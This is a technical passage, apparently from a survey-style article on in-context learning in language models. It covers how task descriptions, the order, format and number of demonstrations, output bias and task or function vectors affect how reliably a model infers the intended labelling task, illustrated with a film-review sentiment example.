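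A model's list of rivals will still be incomplete. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on problems for which the researchers could list every hypothesis that fitted the observations. The models' proposals were often valid, but as the number of possible hypotheses grew, the models repeated themselves and found a smaller share. If a model proposes a given rival 1% of the time, a hundred independent requests have a 37% chance of missing it. The omissions may matter less than that suggests, because a model may also rarely follow the rivals it rarely proposes, but nobody has shown this.

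Drawing some demonstrations at random gives partial protection against rival tasks that nobody has listed, but a short prompt will often include none of the rare inputs that a rival task would label differently from the intended one. The editor should therefore choose some demonstrations by hand to rule out the known rivals and draw the rest at random from the reviews the model will have to label, not just from the most convenient archive.

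## How instructions, order, format and number of examples affect reliability

The editor could rule out genre and length by describing the task in one sentence at the top of the prompt: "Label a review 1 if the critic liked the film and 0 otherwise." In the Bayesian account, a task description changes the prior over tasks, and Nguyen and colleagues calculated how many demonstrations such a change is worth.

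They characterise a description by two properties. Its specificity is how little uncertainty it leaves about the task, provided it is about the right one. "Sort these reviews" leaves a great deal open, while the editor's sentence leaves very little. Its reliability, $p$, is the probability that it is about the right task at all. An instruction may be out of date, or someone may have copied it from another project. With a description in the prompt, the prior becomes

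$$p\,Q_{\text{desc}} + (1-p)\,Q_0,$$

where $Q_{\text{desc}}$ is the distribution of tasks the description points to and $Q_0$ is the prior without a description.

A description's effective sample size is the number of extra demonstrations a predictor would need to reach the same average error without it. If four demonstrations and a description give the same average error as 14 demonstrations alone, the description's effective sample size is ten.

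### A precise description that might be wrong

In the main example, a task is a list of five weights, and each output is a weighted sum of five random inputs plus noise with variance 1. Without a description, each weight has a variance of 10, so the expected squared error is $5 \times 10 = 50$. A description gives a value for each weight, and if it describes the right task, the true weights lie around those values with a standard deviation of 0.1. This reduces the expected squared error to $5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.05$.

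A predictor that starts with almost no information has an error of about $5/(t-6)$ after $t$ demonstrations, which reaches 0.05 at $t = 106$. In general, a reliable description alone gives about the same error as $c + d + 1$ demonstrations alone, where $d$ is the number of weights and $c$ is the precision, here $1/0.1^2 = 100$. The extra $d + 1$ arises because random inputs reveal more about some combinations of weights than about others.

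Suppose there is a 10% chance that the description is about the wrong task. Without demonstrations, the predictor does best by multiplying the named values by 0.9. This scaling raises the error to about 0.55 when the description is right, but the error is about 90 when it is wrong, because the named values then have nothing to do with the task. The average error is 9.5, the same as 4.7 demonstrations would give.

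Nearly 95% of that average comes from the one case in ten where the description is about the wrong task, so making the description more specific hardly helps. Raising the precision from 1 to 100 increases the value of a reliable description from 5.9 to 106 demonstrations, but that of the unreliable one only from 4.1 to 4.7. A similar limit applies to any priors with finite variance, not just normal distributions. A 10% chance that the description is about the wrong task keeps the squared error at 10% or more of its level without the description.

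Demonstrations remove most of this limit because they let the predictor check the description:

| Description | Worth before any demonstrations | Worth after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and certainly right | 106 | 103 |
| Specific, with a 10% chance of being wrong | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Vague but certainly right | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| Specific and right, but about only three of the five weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |

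After 100 demonstrations, the predictor can estimate all five weights well. If the description is right, the estimates typically lie so close to its values that the odds in its favour are millions to one, and the predictor can use the description's full precision. If the description is wrong, the predictor can discard it. Since the description is right nine times in ten, its value approaches 89.9 demonstrations, nine tenths of what a reliable description adds. Its value recovers slowly at first, to 4.6 demonstrations after three, 6.7 after five and 18.5 after eight, because three demonstrations can't determine five weights.

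Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend pairing any instruction that may be wrong with demonstrations. Demonstrations also help when an instruction is incomplete. The description of three weights leaves two unspecified, and those two account for most of the error until demonstrations supply them.

### How well models use descriptions

Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on this regression problem, with precisions of up to 10. Before seeing any demonstrations, the transformers fell furthest short of an ideal predictor when given a fully reliable description, which was worth 14.3 demonstrations to them and 16.1 to the ideal predictor. In the other main settings, the two values were within 0.3 of each other.

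The networks learned during training how much to rely on descriptions, and they kept relying on them to the same degree when the test descriptions were more or less accurate. Networks trained on descriptions that were right 90% of the time got only 60% of the possible benefit from descriptions that were always right. Networks trained on perfect descriptions never learned to check them, so when one test description in ten was wrong, the description increased their error from the sixth demonstration onward. Making 1% of the training descriptions wrong prevented this.

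Language models got a simpler problem, which was to predict the next number in a list drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60. The description gave the curve's mean to within a standard deviation of 10, which is as informative as $60^2/10^2 = 36$ numbers from the list. These are the median values, in demonstrations, over prompts with one, two and four numbers:

| Predictor | Reliable description, no reasoning | Reliable description, with reasoning | 10% chance of being wrong, no reasoning | 10% chance of being wrong, with reasoning |
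|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |

Without reasoning, the models gave the description and the numbers the wrong relative weights, although the prompt stated how precise each was. With reasoning, the best models matched the ideal predictor almost exactly, even when they had to work out from the numbers whether the description was wrong. A predictor that trusted the description at 90% regardless of the numbers would have gained only 0.3.

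Even with reasoning, Olmo 3 7B Think often just repeated the mean in the description when the prompt contained four numbers, though it averaged long lists well. The stronger models also needed the prompt to specify what would be true if the description were wrong. When the description had a 50% chance of being wrong, only 10% of GPT-6 Sol's answers were close to the ideal if the prompt described the mean in that case as "unknown", compared with 90% if it gave the alternative distribution. The "unknown" prompt has no single correct answer, so the low figure reflects missing information in the prompt as much as a weakness in the model.

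In another experiment, which resembles the editor's case more closely, the task was to sort messages into two folders by a hidden rule. The rule was one of 60 that combine two properties, such as "requests a payment and does not concern travel". A note narrowed the possible rules to 20 or to two. Without demonstrations, the broader note was worth nothing, because a quarter of the remaining 20 rules sent any given message to the first folder, the same share as among all 60. With two sorted messages in the prompt as demonstrations, it was worth 1.4 more. The narrower note was worth 3.7 without demonstrations and 11.4 with two. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning came close to the latter figure, at 9.9 and 9.5. So a user who tests an instruction without demonstrations may wrongly conclude that it is useless.

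### Instructions the model has not seen with the task

An instruction can also mislead because its wording is unfamiliar. In an example from Tong and colleagues, a speaker of Indian English writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "reply", but a model that has read a lot of programming text may associate "revert" with undoing a change. They call an instruction supported for a task if pretraining ever paired it with that task, and unsupported otherwise.

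Leaving aside the query's own contribution, the log odds of the intended task $t^*$ against a rival $t$ after an instruction $i$ and $n$ demonstrations are

$$\log\frac{P(t^*)}{P(t)} \;-\; \log\frac{P(i\mid t)}{P(i\mid t^*)} \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_j,y_j\mid t^*)}{P(x_j,y_j\mid t)}.$$

The middle term is the penalty from the instruction. An instruction that applies to the whole prompt adds this penalty once, even if the user repeats it with every demonstration. The last term grows with each informative demonstration and eventually outweighs any fixed penalty. But if each demonstration has a different unfamiliar instruction, each instruction adds a new penalty, and the total may grow as fast as the evidence.

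Take the earlier case of a task with a prior of 1% and demonstrations three times as likely under it as under the alternatives, and add some invented costs:

| Instruction | Demonstrations needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| No cost | 7 |
| One shared instruction, costing 5 nats | 12 |
| A different instruction each time, costing 0.9 nats each | 38 |
| A different instruction each time, costing 1.2 nats each | no number is enough |

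Occasional typos do no lasting harm if their combined effect grows more slowly than the evidence for the task. Familiar paraphrases can help, since each independently chosen paraphrase adds to that evidence.

The formula fails if the instruction is strictly unsupported, because $P(i\mid t^*)$ is then zero, the penalty is infinite, and no demonstrations can steer the model to the intended task. Tong and colleagues avoid this with a continuation assumption. A model represents an instruction as a list of numbers, so they draw a straight line from a supported instruction to the unsupported one, extend the penalty smoothly along it, and assume that its value at the far end is finite. The pretraining data contain no such case, so this value comes from how the network processes nearby instructions. The guarantee for the actual model needs another error term for how far it departs from this idealised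 predictor.

The assumption is less strange than it sounds, because a language model rarely assigns anything zero probability. If pretraining very rarely paired the instruction with the task, the ordinary formula already gives a large but finite penalty. But the theorem doesn't estimate that penalty, so the editor can't use the theorem to work out how many demonstrations would make up for a badly worded instruction.

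To check the prediction, Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B up to 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition. In one version, every demonstration showed a multiplication sign but gave the sum as its answer. In another, the sign varied at random among multiplication, division and subtraction. They tracked how much the log probability of the correct digits changed as they added demonstrations. The changes were large at first and then faded when the sign was always multiplication, but large jumps continued even in long prompts when the sign varied.

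This fits the theory, but the test used a single query and measured stability rather than accuracy. The signs were also familiar symbols given a contrary meaning, so the experiment shows how consistent and inconsistent mismatch differ but doesn't test strictly unsupported instructions.

### Order

The order of demonstrations affects how well a language model performs a task, even when the demonstrations are independent and their order should not matter. In 2021, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues reported in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that some orders of the same demonstrations brought models close to the best results of the time, while others left them near chance.

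More recent measurements show smaller effects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5 nano, on classification and problem-solving. For each task they took ten sets of demonstrations and ten orders, and measured how much accuracy varied when they changed one and kept the other fixed. The standard deviation was 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets. Order mattered nearly as much as the choice of demonstrations in classification, and less in problems with free-form answers. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations.

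With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten random orders would typically differ by about 6 points. Zhao and colleagues found a far larger gap of nearly 40 points on one set of film reviews, though an average over many tasks can hide such cases. Larger models usually varied somewhat less, but Llama 3 8B varied more than the 1B and 3B versions.

Li and colleagues found good orders by testing candidates on other labelled examples. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy, but a random order can already come close to that. For example, if accuracy averages 80% across orders with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 128 orders will score about 85%, and a random order will reach about 94% of that on average. The search worked best with about 250 labelled examples, and someone who had that many could put some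 of them in the prompt instead. Good orders for one of two sets of mathematics problems did no better than random orders on the other.

Order effects, like failures of the martingale property, show that a model is not doing exact Bayesian inference that treats demonstrations as independent. It could still be doing exact Bayesian inference over documents in which later lines depend on earlier ones. Order could also change the output without changing the task the model infers. GPT-3's bias towards recent labels would do this. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias away from recent labels in Qwen2.5 models.

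When a model gives one label 51% probability and the other 49%, a tiny shift in these probabilities can change its answer. A 2-point difference in accuracy is therefore compatible with a nearly correct task posterior, but a fall from 93% to chance is not, unless an output bias explains it.

### Format and wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed formatting details such as separators, spacing and capital letters while keeping the meaning of the prompt the same. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats.

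In newer work, Nguyen and colleagues reworded the description of the mean in three ways, including "about 510, give or take 60". The rewording changed how much models relied on the description when they answered without reasoning. Gemma 4 12B gave the description a weight of 0.34 with the original wording and 1.00 with each alternative, while the ideal weight was 0.50.

Reasoning helped more with some wordings than others. When Haiku 5.5 reasoned before answering, 99% of its answers were close to the ideal if the prompt used "an earlier estimate" and a "standard error", compared with 43% if it used "give or take". With "give or take", the model often repeated the stated mean. That phrase leaves the exact uncertainty of the mean unclear, so part of the gap comes from a difference in meaning. But instructions in ordinary language are often just as loose, so they will probably produce the same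 kind of variation.

The theory of instructions suggests why a consistent layout helps. An odd but uniform layout is like one shared instruction, and additional demonstrations can outweigh its penalty. If the editor pastes in demonstrations from several archives, each with its own field names, the penalties may add up instead. Converting the demonstrations to one layout first is easy, and safer than relying on more of them to compensate.

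### How many demonstrations

How many demonstrations a prompt needs depends on what they have to convey. A handful may be enough to pick out one of several distinct tasks, but error falls much more slowly when the model has to estimate a quantity. In the number-prediction experiment, the ideal predictor's typical error with $n$ demonstrations and no description was about $60/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it took four times as many demonstrations. Learning an unusual labelling scheme with many borderline cases is more like estimating a quantity.

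In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of demonstrations and found large gains over short prompts on a wide range of tasks. Prompts this long are practical because context windows are now far larger than GPT-3's, but the user pays to process every demonstration.

More demonstrations help only if the model can combine them. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning matched the ideal predictor's error after 64 numbers, while Qwen3.5 9B stopped improving after about 32. The typical error of gpt-oss-20b rose from 19.0 at 32 numbers to 24.7 at 64 because it made more arithmetic mistakes on the longer list. Over the same range, the ideal predictor's error fell from 10.0 to 7.4. The editor should therefore test several prompt lengths rather than assume that the longest is best.

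### Which demonstrations

A user can choose demonstrations that separate rival tasks, and can also choose different demonstrations for each query. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) did the latter in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, for agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. They used AppWorld, where an agent uses simulated apps for tasks such as sending emails and making payments. Each demonstration was a complete record of an agent's thoughts, actions and results on another task.

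Adding the record of the single most similar task raised the success rate by 29 points over a prompt without demonstrations and by 16 points over a prompt with a fixed, handwritten record. When several records fit in the prompt, choosing a set that covered the necessary steps worked better than choosing each record for its similarity to the task, since the most similar records may all show the same step. Each additional record added roughly 100,000 tokens per task. Short extracts matched to the agent's current step also helped and added almost no tokens.

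Choosing similar reviews would also help the editor because the reviews most similar to a comedy review will mostly be of comedies, so genre can't explain why their labels differ. But this works only if the archive includes comedies that critics disliked, and the first magazine's archive had none.

#### Predicting whether a prompt will succeed

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, trained small classifiers to predict whether a given set of demonstrations would lead the model to the right answer, instead of searching for the best set. They first ran Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each training query with many random sets, each containing one demonstration per label, and recorded how often the model answered correctly. They trained one classifier to estimate a query's difficulty from its text, and others to predict whether a particular set would work for a particular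 query. For a new query, the system draws random sets until one of these set-checking classifiers accepts one, then runs the language model once.

These success rates show how much selection can achieve. The table sorts the test queries by how Llama 3 8B did on them across 1,000 random sets:

| Dataset | Nearly always right | Depends on the demonstrations | Almost never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 94.0% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
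| Film reviews, five labels | 43.7% | 17.9% | 38.4% |
| Question types | 64.4% | 28.1% | 7.4% |
| News topics | 81.5% | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| Entailment | 62.9% | 11.2% | 25.8% |

Choosing better demonstrations of this kind could hardly improve results on two-label sentiment, and it seemed unable to help with more than a third of the five-label sentiment queries. Some of those queries may have debatable labels. Others may need a stronger model, since the share of entailment queries that Qwen almost never answered correctly was only 9.9%.

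The system averaged 77.6% accuracy with Llama and 82.9% with Qwen. Random demonstrations gave 73.3% and 77.8%, and BM25, a standard search method that picks demonstrations sharing words with the query, gave 74.8% and 80.5%. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 150 queries, so the lead over BM25 is about four queries per dataset. The lead over random demonstrations is larger and therefore more convincing, though it also depends on small samples.

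The system can also flag queries that are likely to fail. It flagged 2.2% of queries, and 88.3% of those were ones the model almost never got right. But such queries made up about a sixth of the total, so the system flagged only around one in eight of them.

Wang and colleagues note that the judges may become unreliable if the source of the demonstrations or the format changes. The judges also learn what counts as success from labelled training queries. If those queries came from the first magazine, a judge would classify demonstrations that led the model to sort by genre as successful, because all the answers would be correct.

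### Do demonstrations still help strong models?

Several studies suggest that demonstrations matter less as models improve. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Demonstrations raised the accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku by 25 points and an early version of GPT-4o by 16. The best models gained little, and Claude 3 Opus lost almost 7 points.

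*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gave strong models eight worked solutions, retrieved to suit each problem. They usually did no better than without demonstrations, and sometimes did worse. The paper concludes that the solutions mainly taught the models the format of the answer. This makes sense for mathematics, because a well-posed problem already makes the task clear.

Adding demonstrations to a prompt that already works can also reduce accuracy. In *Absurd World* (2026), which alters everyday situations to test reasoning, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved every problem in the basic test without demonstrations. With them, its accuracy fell to between 88% and 98%, depending on the alteration. A perfect score cannot improve, so this result doesn't show how demonstrations would affect accuracy on harder tasks.

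Demonstrations look more useful in text classification. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four demonstrations typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1% to 3%. They often improved the much smaller Qwen3-8B's scores by more than 10%, but lowered them on one task. GPT-5.2 gained most, nearly 4%, on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm. Descriptions of such tasks often don't specify how annotators labelled borderline cases, which demonstrations can show.

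The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues also show that strong models can still learn from demonstrations. When reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 used demonstrations almost perfectly on problems where the prompt gave no other way to find the answer. Strong models gain little from demonstrations when the query and instruction already determine the task, because the posterior is then close to 1 before the first demonstration. An editor who wants ordinary sentiment labels from a strong model may need only the instruction. If the labels must follow the magazine's own view of mixed reviews, the editor still needs demonstrations and should compare results with and without them on such reviews.

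## How to tell a changed task from a changed output

Suppose the editor adds two reviews to a working prompt, and the model now labels the review of a slapstick comedy without a laugh "positive" instead of "negative". This one label doesn't show whether the model has started labelling by genre instead of sentiment, or has become more likely to answer "positive" for every review, perhaps because both new reviews were positive and came last. In the first case the editor needs to add a badly reviewed comedy, while in the second, balancing the labels may be enough.

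The mixture formula can express the difference once it includes output bias. Let $b(y)$ be a factor that favours or disfavours an answer $y$ equally under every task and for every query. Then

$$P(y\mid \text{prompt}) \;\propto\; b(y)\sum_t P(y\mid x,t)\,P(t\mid \text{prompt}),$$

where $\propto$ means that the actual probabilities are these values divided by their sum. Demonstrations change the inferred task when they move the task posterior, $P(t\mid\text{prompt})$. They change only the output when they move $b(y)$.

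With a weight of 0.7 on sentiment and 0.3 on genre, the failed slapstick in the earlier example has a 0.32 probability of "positive". Swapping the weights raises that probability to 0.68, and so does a bias that multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 4.5.

| Query | Original probability of "positive" | After swapping the task weights | After adding the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slapstick comedy without a laugh | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
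| Superb submarine thriller | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Very funny wedding comedy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Dull biography of a general | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The thriller review helps the editor tell a changed task from a changed output. A bias of this kind multiplies the odds of "positive" by the same factor for every review, so it moves all the probabilities in the same direction, whereas a move towards genre raises the probability for panned comedies and lowers it for admired dramas. The editor therefore needs disagreement queries of both kinds. A bias also never changes how the reviews rank by their probability of "positive", so if the slapstick now ranks above the thriller, the task has changed.

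As another check, the editor could change the answer format. The demonstrations would stay the same, but the model would be asked to answer A where the label would be "positive" and B where it would be "negative", with the letters swapped for half of the queries. A preference for genre should still show in the answers, whereas a bias towards the word "positive" favours neither letter. The check works only if the model can follow the extra instruction.

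Disagreement queries can also reveal copying. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses prompts that define word endings in an invented language and give examples of three of the four possible combinations. The query asks for the fourth combination on a new word. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

### Measuring and removing output bias

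A content-free input, such as "N/A" in place of a review, lets you measure the bias directly. If every task gives both labels a probability of 0.5 on this input, the task posterior drops out of the formula, and any remaining difference between the labels' probabilities comes from $b(y)$. The bias in the example would give "positive" a probability of 82%.

Zhao and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 after tracing much of GPT-3's instability to three biases, including majority-label bias, towards labels that are frequent in the prompt, and recency bias, towards labels near its end. Recency bias can be the stronger of the two. After three positive demonstrations and a final negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of film reviews negative. On factual questions with four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated a demonstrated answer, although only 24.7% should have.

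Common-token bias comes from pretraining and makes a model favour frequent words. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common categories, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". On the same dataset, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues found that such drops occurred because the model repeated the demonstration's label. For classification, this repetition is a simpler explanation of why one demonstration can lower accuracy than an unfamiliar layout or a wrongly inferred task.

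Their remedy, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free input and rescales:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)/p_{\text{N/A}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')/p_{\text{N/A}}(y')}.$$

If "N/A" is neutral, $p_{\text{N/A}}(y)$ is proportional to $b(y)$, so the division removes the bias exactly. In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, so after calibration a review needs a probability above 61.8%, instead of 50%, to be labeled positive. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three content-free inputs and improved average accuracy by up to 30.0 points.

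They also found a prompt for which raising the cut-off to 68% would have brought accuracy to 94%. The model had already separated good reviews from bad ones, and only its cut-off was wrong. Calibration can't fix a wrong task this way, because it doesn't change how the model ranks the reviews. If the model sorts by genre, no cut-off will make the slapstick negative and the thriller positive.

However, "N/A" is not always neutral. A model that sorts by genre might reasonably label it negative because it is not a comedy, and the editor would then mistake part of the task for a bias.

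### When every demonstration has the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested an extreme form of majority-label bias on six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. Each prompt had eight demonstrations with the same label, followed by a query that called for the other label. In the main task, the models chose between "dog" and "cat" for descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks". With eight "cat" labels, they got at most 12% of the dogs right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Three of the models also scored below 15% on sentiment, temperature and size.

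The fall looks larger than it is because Liu scored only the dogs. A model that always answers "cat" gets 0% of the dogs and 100% of the cats right, so its overall accuracy is at chance.

It is also unclear whether this is a bias, because eight "cat" labels are strong evidence for the task "always answer cat", as Liu acknowledges. Adding an exception can help distinguish a bias from an inferred task. A predictor that ignores order would rule out "always answer cat" after a single "dog" label, wherever it appeared. In Liu's test, a correct "dog" demonstration just before the query raised accuracy on dogs from 0% to 100%, but the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. This looks like recency bias, and the model may have begun to copy "dog". However, Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dogs right with seven "cat" labels and none with eight, which would make sense if one exception is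 enough to rule out the constant task.

Contextual calibration removed the effect on an arithmetic task but left a 40-point gap on dogs and cats. So either the content-free input gave a poor estimate of the bias, or the demonstrations did more than shift the odds equally for every query.

When the demonstrations had meaningless labels drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account, under which meaningless labels should be uninformative and "dog" should return. But even meaningless labels are informative, because if every entry in a list ends in a nonsense word, the next one probably will too, whatever rule selects the word. The low probability of "dog" also doesn't prove that the labels suppressed it. In a related test with four animals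 and no demonstrations, the correct word also had a probability of at most 0.2%, yet three models chose it over the other animals 80% to 95% of the time.

Liu also looked for the effect inside the networks with the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's intermediate state into word probabilities. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" almost every time, but by layer 14 it never did. Liu concludes that the model finds the right answer and later layers override it. But all the queries were dogs, so a lens biased towards "dog" in those layers would have looked equally accurate. Even a real override would fit both explanations, since a model following "always answer cat" might still recognise the dog first.

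Liu found clearer evidence of where the effect arises by copying attention outputs at three layers of Pythia-1B from a run with balanced labels into a run with only "cat" labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% that balanced labels produced. Liu suggests ending a prompt with a correctly labelled demonstration from another class, but given the recency result, this might only shift the bias to the other label.

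### Asking the model to state the rule

The editor can't just ask the model which rule it was following. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion weights on rules known in advance. Each input had seven or eight attributes with values of low, medium or high. Each rule used at most three or four of these attributes and required all of its conditions, at least one, or some minimum number to hold. The prompts had 100 or 200 demonstrations, enough to exclude every other rule of the permitted kind, so ambiguity can't explain the models' errors.

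The models labelled 67% to 83% of new queries correctly. Applying the rules they stated to the same queries gave the correct label for only 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. No model listed exactly the relevant attributes, and on average they named about seven, nearly all of those available. The stated rules also gave the wrong label for 32% to 39% of the queries that the models had answered correctly. Accuracy was substantially higher when the researchers supplied the true rule, so difficulty in applying a rule was not the main cause of these errors.

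The inferred task depends on the model's answers, so a rule the model states is at most indirect evidence about that task. The gap shows that this evidence can be poor, but not that the models had inferred the true rule and couldn't state it. The demonstrations identified the rule completely, so a model that had inferred it should have scored far above 83%. The models may have been giving each query the label of the demonstrations it most resembled, which would often work and would leave no short rule to state.

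Liu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-weight model to state rules. On rules with a minimum number of conditions, the share it recovered completely rose from 0% to 96%, but its prediction accuracy fell from 64% to 50%, which is chance. Training on both skills brought complete recovery to 97% and prediction accuracy to 98%. So a model can also state the right rule and fail to use it, at least after training that rewards only stating it. The editor can treat a stated rule as one more candidate, but still needs to test it with disagreement queries.

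### Taking a task out of the prompt

Researchers can also look for the inferred task inside the network, by trying to extract something that makes the model perform the task without the demonstrations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, did this with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". Their method has four steps:

1. Put the demonstrations in a prompt, followed by a dummy query such as "Plum →".
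2. Run the model up to a chosen middle layer and save its hidden state at the final arrow, which is a list of numbers called the task vector.
3. Start a new run that contains only the real query and an arrow.
4. At the same layer, replace the hidden state at the arrow with the saved vector, and let the model finish.

The dummy query ensures that the vector contains nothing about the real query. In the second run, the model has no access to the demonstrations, so any information from them must come through the vector. On 18 simple tasks, including translation and naming capitals, the vector preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy reached with demonstrations in the prompt. Without the vector or demonstrations, accuracy was only 10% to 20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses essentially this comparison as its criterion for whether a task vector has formed.

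Hendel and colleagues also inserted the vector for one task into a prompt with demonstrations of another. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. A fixed preference for certain words could hardly explain this, because the right output was different for every verb.

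Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrated a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They kept the heads with the largest effects across tasks, which were 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task. They added this vector to the hidden state about a third of the way through the network.

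On six tasks, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models could answer with ten demonstrations. The vector also worked in new formats. When GPT-J continued ordinary sentences such as 'The word "x" means', the vector for opposites raised the share of continuations containing the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

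Todd and colleagues also tested whether the vector only made certain answers more likely. They converted it into word probabilities and built a new vector that matched it on the 100 most probable words. For opposites, accuracy fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the new one. For capitals, where a short list covers many of the possible answers, it fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%. The original vectors therefore do more than favour likely outputs, although for some tasks that preference accounts for much of the effect.

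Some vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues added the vector for copying the last item of a list to the one for naming the capital of the first country, then subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten demonstrations of that task. The same approach reached only 6% accuracy at translating the last word into French, compared with 45% with demonstrations.

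### What a single vector leaves out

These vectors work best for short, precise tasks. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that function vectors did well on opposites and capitals but poorly on broader tasks such as making text less toxic. The vector made the model worse at continuing a negative sentence in a positive tone.

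*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (2026) proves a limit on how well any fixed task representation, including a fixed vector, can reproduce one-to-one pairings of words. The title suggests that demonstrations of a rule compress better than a list of pairs because a rule such as "add -s" is the same for every word, while arbitrary pairs have to be stored one by one.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, replace the single vector with an adjustment to every attention head. A head's output is a weighted average of information from earlier positions in the text. Let $w$ be the share of attention that goes to positions outside the demonstrations, $u'$ the output the head would have if it could see only those positions, and $c$ the demonstrations' contribution. The head's actual output is then

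$$u = w\,u' + c.$$

If a head gives 60% of its attention to the demonstrations, $w$ is 0.4. The equation is exact, but it would also hold if any other text replaced the demonstrations. Whether it captures a task depends on whether $w$ and $c$ stay much the same from one query to the next.

To test this, Xiong and colleagues ran each model with eight demonstrations and 32 sample queries and averaged $w$ and $c$ for each head, layer and type of position. They called the resulting set of numbers a task operator. On a new query without demonstrations, they multiplied each head's output by its $w$ and added its $c$. Because $u'$ depends on the query, so does the size of the adjustment. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

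| Method | English to French | Reversing a list | Removing duplicates | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| Task vector | 49.2% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 73.7% |
| Function vector | 36.7% | 21.1% | 57.0% | 63.6% |
| Task operator | 67.2% | 60.2% | 65.6% | 78.6% |
| Eight demonstrations in the prompt | 68.8% | 67.2% | 76.6% | 90.8% |

The large gains on reversing a list suggest that demonstrations influence how the model processes the whole query, not just its state at the final position. In Qwen3-4B, an operator lost most of its effect on that task when it was applied only to the fixed words of the prompt, such as "Input" and "Output".

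The mathematics results are harder to interpret. Xiong and colleagues counted whatever followed "The answer is" as the model's answer, and that phrase appeared in the demonstrations but not in the bare prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from the answer format. Consistent with this, an operator extracted from school mathematics raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on competition problems from 23.6% to 51.2%, the same gain as an operator extracted from competition problems. A general habit of working in steps could also have carried over. Neither explanation requires a representation of the particular task.

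### How the representation changes with more demonstrations

Function vectors build up from individual demonstrations, loosely as the log odds do in the Bayesian account. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained a separate vector for each demonstration by letting the final position of a prompt attend to only one demonstration at a time. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the two pointed in the same direction).

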